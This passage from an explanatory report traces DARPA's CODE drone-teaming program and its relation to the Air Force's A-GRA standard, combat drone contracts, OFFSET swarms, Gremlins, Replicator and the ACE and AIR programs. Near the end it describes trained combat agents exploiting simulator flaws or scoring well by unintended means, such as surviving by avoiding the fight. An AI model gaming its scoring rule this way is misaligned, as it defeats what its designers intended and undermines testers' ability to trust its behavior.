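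CODE could also have survived through Raytheon, the company that wrote it. In July 2023 Raytheon's parent, RTX, merged its collaborative autonomy teams into Collins Aerospace, another of its businesses. Collins Aerospace (2024) described the merger in an award nomination for a different program, which developed software for teaming drones with fighter pilots and had more than $300 million in government funding. The company delivered that program's architecture, behaviors and development kit to a central Pentagon repository, and several other firms obtained and reused them. The nomination does not connect this work with CODE, and Collins may have inherited people or ideas from CODE without its software.

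### How A-GRA divides the work

A-GRA, the U.S. Air Force's autonomy standard, separates flight software from mission software, as General Atomics had demonstrated with CODE in 2020. According to the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer builds the "flight autonomy," which performs the primary flight functions, and a different company can supply the "mission autonomy," which handles the tactics and the mission.

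If a fighter pilot orders a drone to patrol an area, the mission software plans the patrol and sends the plan to the flight software in a standard form. The flight software works out how that particular aircraft should move its control surfaces and set its engine, and reports back on what the aircraft is doing. The mission software has to process the standard messages but does not need the details of the flight controls.

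The Air Force can replace one company's mission software with another's if both use the same messages. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, such a change takes "hours rather than months". The page also lists a flight in which Anduril's YFQ-44A, a prototype combat drone, started under Shield AI's Hivemind software and switched to Anduril's Lattice in the air.

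The Air Force expects the separation to let it change mission software without reassessing the aircraft's airworthiness each time. It also wants to avoid "vendor lock", in which only the original supplier can upgrade a system. In July 2026 it published A-GRA together with the Agile Mission Suite standard so that developers could build to both, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

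Even with a common interface, each new combination of software and aircraft will still need integration work and testing. Collins, which sells mission software, warned in its nomination that open architectures "do not necessarily offer true plug-and-play integration" and that behaviors written for one use rarely apply directly to another. Ground testing in its own program had exposed an undocumented discrepancy in an aircraft's flight-control unit that the company said would have been catastrophic in flight.

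CODE's Units of Portability, its components with standard interfaces, had a similar purpose. But DARPA handed over a working system that the government owned, including the behaviors, whereas A-GRA chiefly specifies how the parts must connect and leaves companies to compete over the behaviors. A supplier can comply with A-GRA without using any of CODE, and the Navy could in principle adapt CODE to comply as well.

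A-GRA does come with some software, so the contrast is not absolute. The consortium that developed A-GRA also standardized reference code and produced a development kit for suppliers, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. If any of CODE survives in the Air Force's program, it is more likely to be in this government-provided software than in the interface definitions.

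### The Air Force's combat drones in 2026

The Air Force's CCA program is the main user of A-GRA. Its first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, where the Y marks a prototype. In February 2026 the service announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that it was implementing the standard on both aircraft with software from two other companies.

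Collins's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A for four hours while one person managed the flight from the ground, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind flew the YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert.

In April a YFQ-42A crashed during a test in California. General Atomics said the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company corrected the software and resumed flying about a month later. The fault was in the flight software, which is separate from the mission software, so better mission software would not have prevented the crash.

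An Air Force official told DefenseScoop that the accident did not influence the decision to put the aircraft into production (*Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*, 2026). In June the service awarded production contracts to both manufacturers, four months ahead of schedule. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and requested $996.5 million for fiscal 2027 to begin buying them.

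The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. It gave six-year framework contracts to Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. All six must keep their software compliant with A-GRA, and the service will pay the full license fee only if the product meets its users' needs.

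Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, then compare the available software again in a large fly-off at the three-year point. General Atomics, which had flown CODE on its Avenger, can still sell licenses but is not among the three funded competitors. Collins's parent company also owns the business that wrote CODE's final version.

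In October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight, giving high-level directions that the drone's software turned into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) does not identify the software's supplier. The 309th Software Engineering Group took part, as it had in the Avenger's 2025 flight with the government stack. Government software may therefore have been involved, but the group may instead have worked on the F-22's side of the connection.

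Collaborative combat aircraft first flew in formation using Hivemind, commercial software that the Navy had also chosen for its BQM-177A targets. Stassis (2026) reported on November 10 in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that the drones had also carried out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range.

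## How CODE compares with OFFSET and other drone-teaming programs

In October 2017, while Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were still competing to finish CODE, DARPA announced the first contracts for OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Like CODE, OFFSET put one person in command of a team of robots, but it was designed for small infantry units fighting in cities. Each unit would have up to 250 small drones and ground robots to scout streets where buildings block the view and radio signals, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarm Systems Integrators Demonstrate Tactics to Conduct Urban Raid* (2020).

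OFFSET therefore ran alongside CODE and did not grow out of it. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) name a different project as OFFSET's "direct predecessor". Timothy Chung, who later managed OFFSET, led that project, in which two people controlled fifty drones at once.

### Commanding a swarm in a city

DARPA chose two "integrators", Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, to build complete swarm systems. Smaller companies and universities added parts in short "sprints". Heron Systems, for example, wrote software that let robots auction tasks among themselves, so a robot out of contact with the commander could still receive tasks through nearby robots.

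In Raytheon BBN's system, the commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Pointing at a building brought up a menu of tactics. If the commander chose "Surveil", a central program called the dispatcher picked the nearest suitable drones, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height, planned its own route and descended to inspect its part of the building. The commander could also load a prepared plan and release it phase by phase. Northrop Grumman's system used gesture commands that worked on laptops, touchscreens and headsets.

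In the field experiments, printed markers stood for bombs, hostile fighters and clues. Some had Bluetooth transmitters that could "disable" a robot that came too close. The markers were easy for a camera to read, so the experiments did not test whether the robots could recognize a real fighter. The test design for CODE's final phase had the same limitation.

### Fort Campbell, November 2021

DARPA held six field experiments for OFFSET, the first at a New York fire department training site in March 2018 and the last at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky–Tennessee border. Raytheon BBN had planned to bring 250 vehicles to Fort Campbell but had only 183, which cost about $750 to $3,900 each. Northrop Grumman brought 274. The two companies' combined operations involved more than 300 vehicles, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

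One Northrop Grumman user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A Raytheon BBN operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. Northrop Grumman also said its swarm found about 600 of the planted items in roughly 20 minutes. The town contained 1,901 distinct markers, but some items may have had several, so the share of items the swarm found is uncertain.

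These ratios of robots to operators do not show how many people a swarm needs. Northrop Grumman's team had a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a "health engineer" and a field operations officer, with eight or nine people supporting them. Raytheon BBN's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before someone had to change their batteries.

### How hard the commander worked

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of Raytheon BBN's two commanders and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while other instruments recorded speech and background noise. Software used these data to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, and classed scores of 60 or more as overload.

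Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while a commander was working out which vehicles were still active and which needed attention.

Pace seems to have affected workload more than the number of vehicles did. On November 16 the team launched as many vehicles as it could for visiting officials, and 16 percent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, yet the share fell below 5 percent. Part of the drop may reflect lower stress, since stress can raise heart rate and make the workload estimates too high.

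The evidence has other weaknesses. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week, so the results are weak evidence of how a newly trained soldier would perform. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, although one commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed in every session. Because of rain, four of the twelve measured sessions took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

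The "100 robots" included simulated vehicles. The team had 91 real vehicles ready on November 16, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles after the simulated ones joined, so at least 12 were simulated. The 103 vehicles were not necessarily all moving at once.

### OFFSET and CODE side by side

| | CODE | OFFSET |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Light propeller aircraft, standing in for larger and faster ones | Small drones and backpack-sized ground robots |
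| Most real vehicles reported under one commander | 6 | 174 |
| Setting | Long-range missions against air defenses | A few city blocks |
| Communications | Terse messages, and designed for long losses of radio and GPS | Commander nearby with a reliable link, though robots could drop out for a time |
| Library of behaviors | About 20 chosen in Phase 1, with a kit for adding more | A shared "tactics exchange" with contributions from outside teams |
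| Human's role | Set objectives and approve team actions while the link lasted | Choose, adjust and stop tactics throughout |

The most important difference is in communications. Raytheon BBN's robots needed line of sight to a cellular base station, and even neighboring drones could exchange data only through it. Northrop Grumman's robots could relay messages for one another. Raytheon BBN's robots planned their routes on board and could cope with short gaps in the connection, but on November 17 repeated network failures disrupted the first hour and a half of a session and initially kept the swarm on the ground.

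DARPA reported that CODE's aircraft kept working without communications at Yuma, but they faced only simulated jamming. Raytheon BBN's network actually broke down. CODE's design was more ambitious, but its tests did not show how well it would handle a faulty radio.

Both programs used the idea of a play. Adams said an OFFSET commander "can select a play" and adjust it like a football quarterback, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Some organizations also worked on both programs. Raytheon wrote CODE's final software, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built CODE's test network flew aircraft at Fort Campbell. Ideas or software could have passed between the programs through these organizations, but DARPA's account of the final experiment does not mention CODE, and no known source documents any reuse.

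### Gremlins

Gremlins, a DARPA program to launch drones from an aircraft and catch them in flight, has a firmer link to CODE. Scott Wierzbanowski managed both programs. In an interview a year after CODE ended, he said DARPA had transferred CODE to NAVAIR and planned to put its software on the Gremlins drones, according to AFCEA's *Gremlins to Use Collaborative Autonomy Technology*. This would happen in a fourth phase of about 27 months, partly funded by the Air Force. One operator would launch, control and recover several drones from a host aircraft.

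Wierzbanowski praised CODE's demonstrations but also called the software "somewhat brittle". He said certain things would make it "hang up a little bit" or do something other than what the operator wanted. He hoped to use the new phase to work out how drones should reconnect or replan after losing communications, and how they should handle threats that appeared without warning. DARPA had presented similar abilities as successes at Yuma, so his remarks help show how much work the software still needed.

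Several midair docking attempts failed during nine flights in 2020, according to Aerospace America. On October 29, 2021, a C-130 transport plane finally caught a drone with a mechanical arm and a tether. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-130 Catches an X-61 Gremlins Vehicle in Airborne Recovery Test* reports that another drone crashed that month, leaving DARPA with three. The October flights used one drone at a time, so they did not test teamwork between drones.

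DARPA still wanted the Gremlins program to recover four drones in 30 minutes and then test sensors on them. Aerospace America's account of those plans does not mention CODE. DARPA clearly intended to reuse the CODE software on Gremlins, but there is no known public record that the software flew on those drones.

### Replicator

The Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023 to counter China by quickly fielding large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. The program focused more on buying and delivering drones than on making them cooperate. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that swarming "would likely require further advancements" in artificial intelligence, networking or both. A military with thousands of drones may still need a person to direct each one, a limitation CODE was supposed to remove.

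Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Replicator was struggling by 2025. Congress was criticizing its slow progress, and it had no permanent office or steady funding. Late that year the Pentagon folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which The Washington Times (2025) places within U.S. Special Operations Command. DAWG is working on larger, longer-range attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). These are closer than most small expendable drones to the aircraft DARPA had in mind for CODE.

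DAWG had $225.9 million in the fiscal 2026 budget. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. The requested amount does not show which software the drones would use. Like CODE, Replicator and DAWG are concerned with operating many drones at once, but no publicly known evidence connects either to CODE's software or staff.

### Air Combat Evolution and its successor

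DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program developed AI agents for dogfights, in which aircraft maneuver against each other within sight. CODE decided where an aircraft should go and left the flying to its autopilot, whereas an ACE agent had to fly the aircraft itself during the fight. In less than three years, the agents went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real, specially modified one in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

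The follow-on program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is closer to CODE's subject. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the program aims to have several aircraft fight together beyond visual range, first with F-16s that have a pilot aboard and then with an unmanned combat aircraft. Such a team has to decide which aircraft should search, which should attack and when, using incomplete information from different sensors.

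AIR made its first autonomous flight in July 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Aerospace America reports that a test pilot took off in a modified F-16, handed control to the software and took it back to land. The next step is to move from single aircraft to several, program manager Patrick Highland says in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. The July flight therefore tested the aircraft and its software more than the teamwork AIR is meant to develop.

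AIR's origin in ACE is well documented. The U.S. Air Force says the F-16 modification project began under ACE and will serve AIR. AIR's only publicly known connection to CODE is a similar aim.

### From written plays to learned behavior

ACE's agents also illustrate a change in how engineers produce tactics. People wrote OFFSET's tactics, and Ledé's comments about plays suggest that they wrote CODE's too. Raytheon BBN's "Nudge" tactic is a simple example. If other vehicles blocked a drone for too long, the commander could order a nudge, and the drone would climb a set distance and plan a new route. Because an engineer had foreseen the problem and written the response, a tester could block a drone on purpose and check that it climbed.

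The weakness is that somebody has to foresee each kind of problem. If none of its rules fits a situation, a drone may stop or follow an unsuitable rule. That may be part of what Wierzbanowski meant by "brittle", though he did not explain the cause.

With reinforcement learning, engineers write a simulator and a scoring rule instead of writing the responses. This suits air combat, where an opponent reacts to every move and a written list of cases would soon become unmanageable. An agent can also discover maneuvers the engineers had not considered, and the engineers can retrain it against a new missile. In February 2026, a Lockheed Martin agent trained in simulation flew missile-evasion tests on the same modified F-16 that ACE had used, according to Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*.

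Learning is harder for a team than for one aircraft. If four aircraft win a simulated fight, the training method has to determine which aircraft's actions helped. Each aircraft must also learn to cooperate with teammates whose behavior keeps changing.

Testing becomes harder too. Scheidt and colleagues had already argued that nobody could test software like CODE exhaustively. Testers can at least read the rules in written plays and look for cases where they might fail, but they have to infer a trained neural network's behavior from the situations they try. The agent may have learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as a sensor that never loses its target, or to score well in a way its designers did not want, such as surviving by avoiding the fight. Retraining to fix one fault can also change behavior that had already passed its tests, so engineers have to repeat much of the work.

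James Valpiani, who managed AIR until 2026, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI", according to DARPA. Pilots in AIR's F-16s monitor the agents and can take over, but this safeguard will end when the software moves to an unmanned aircraft.

Engineers can combine the two methods, as General Atomics did in 2022 when it used CODE to connect trained agents to a simulation. They can also keep flight boundaries and the list of permitted targets in written rules outside the trained agent. Testers can then check those limits separately, but they must still test whether the agent's tactics work.
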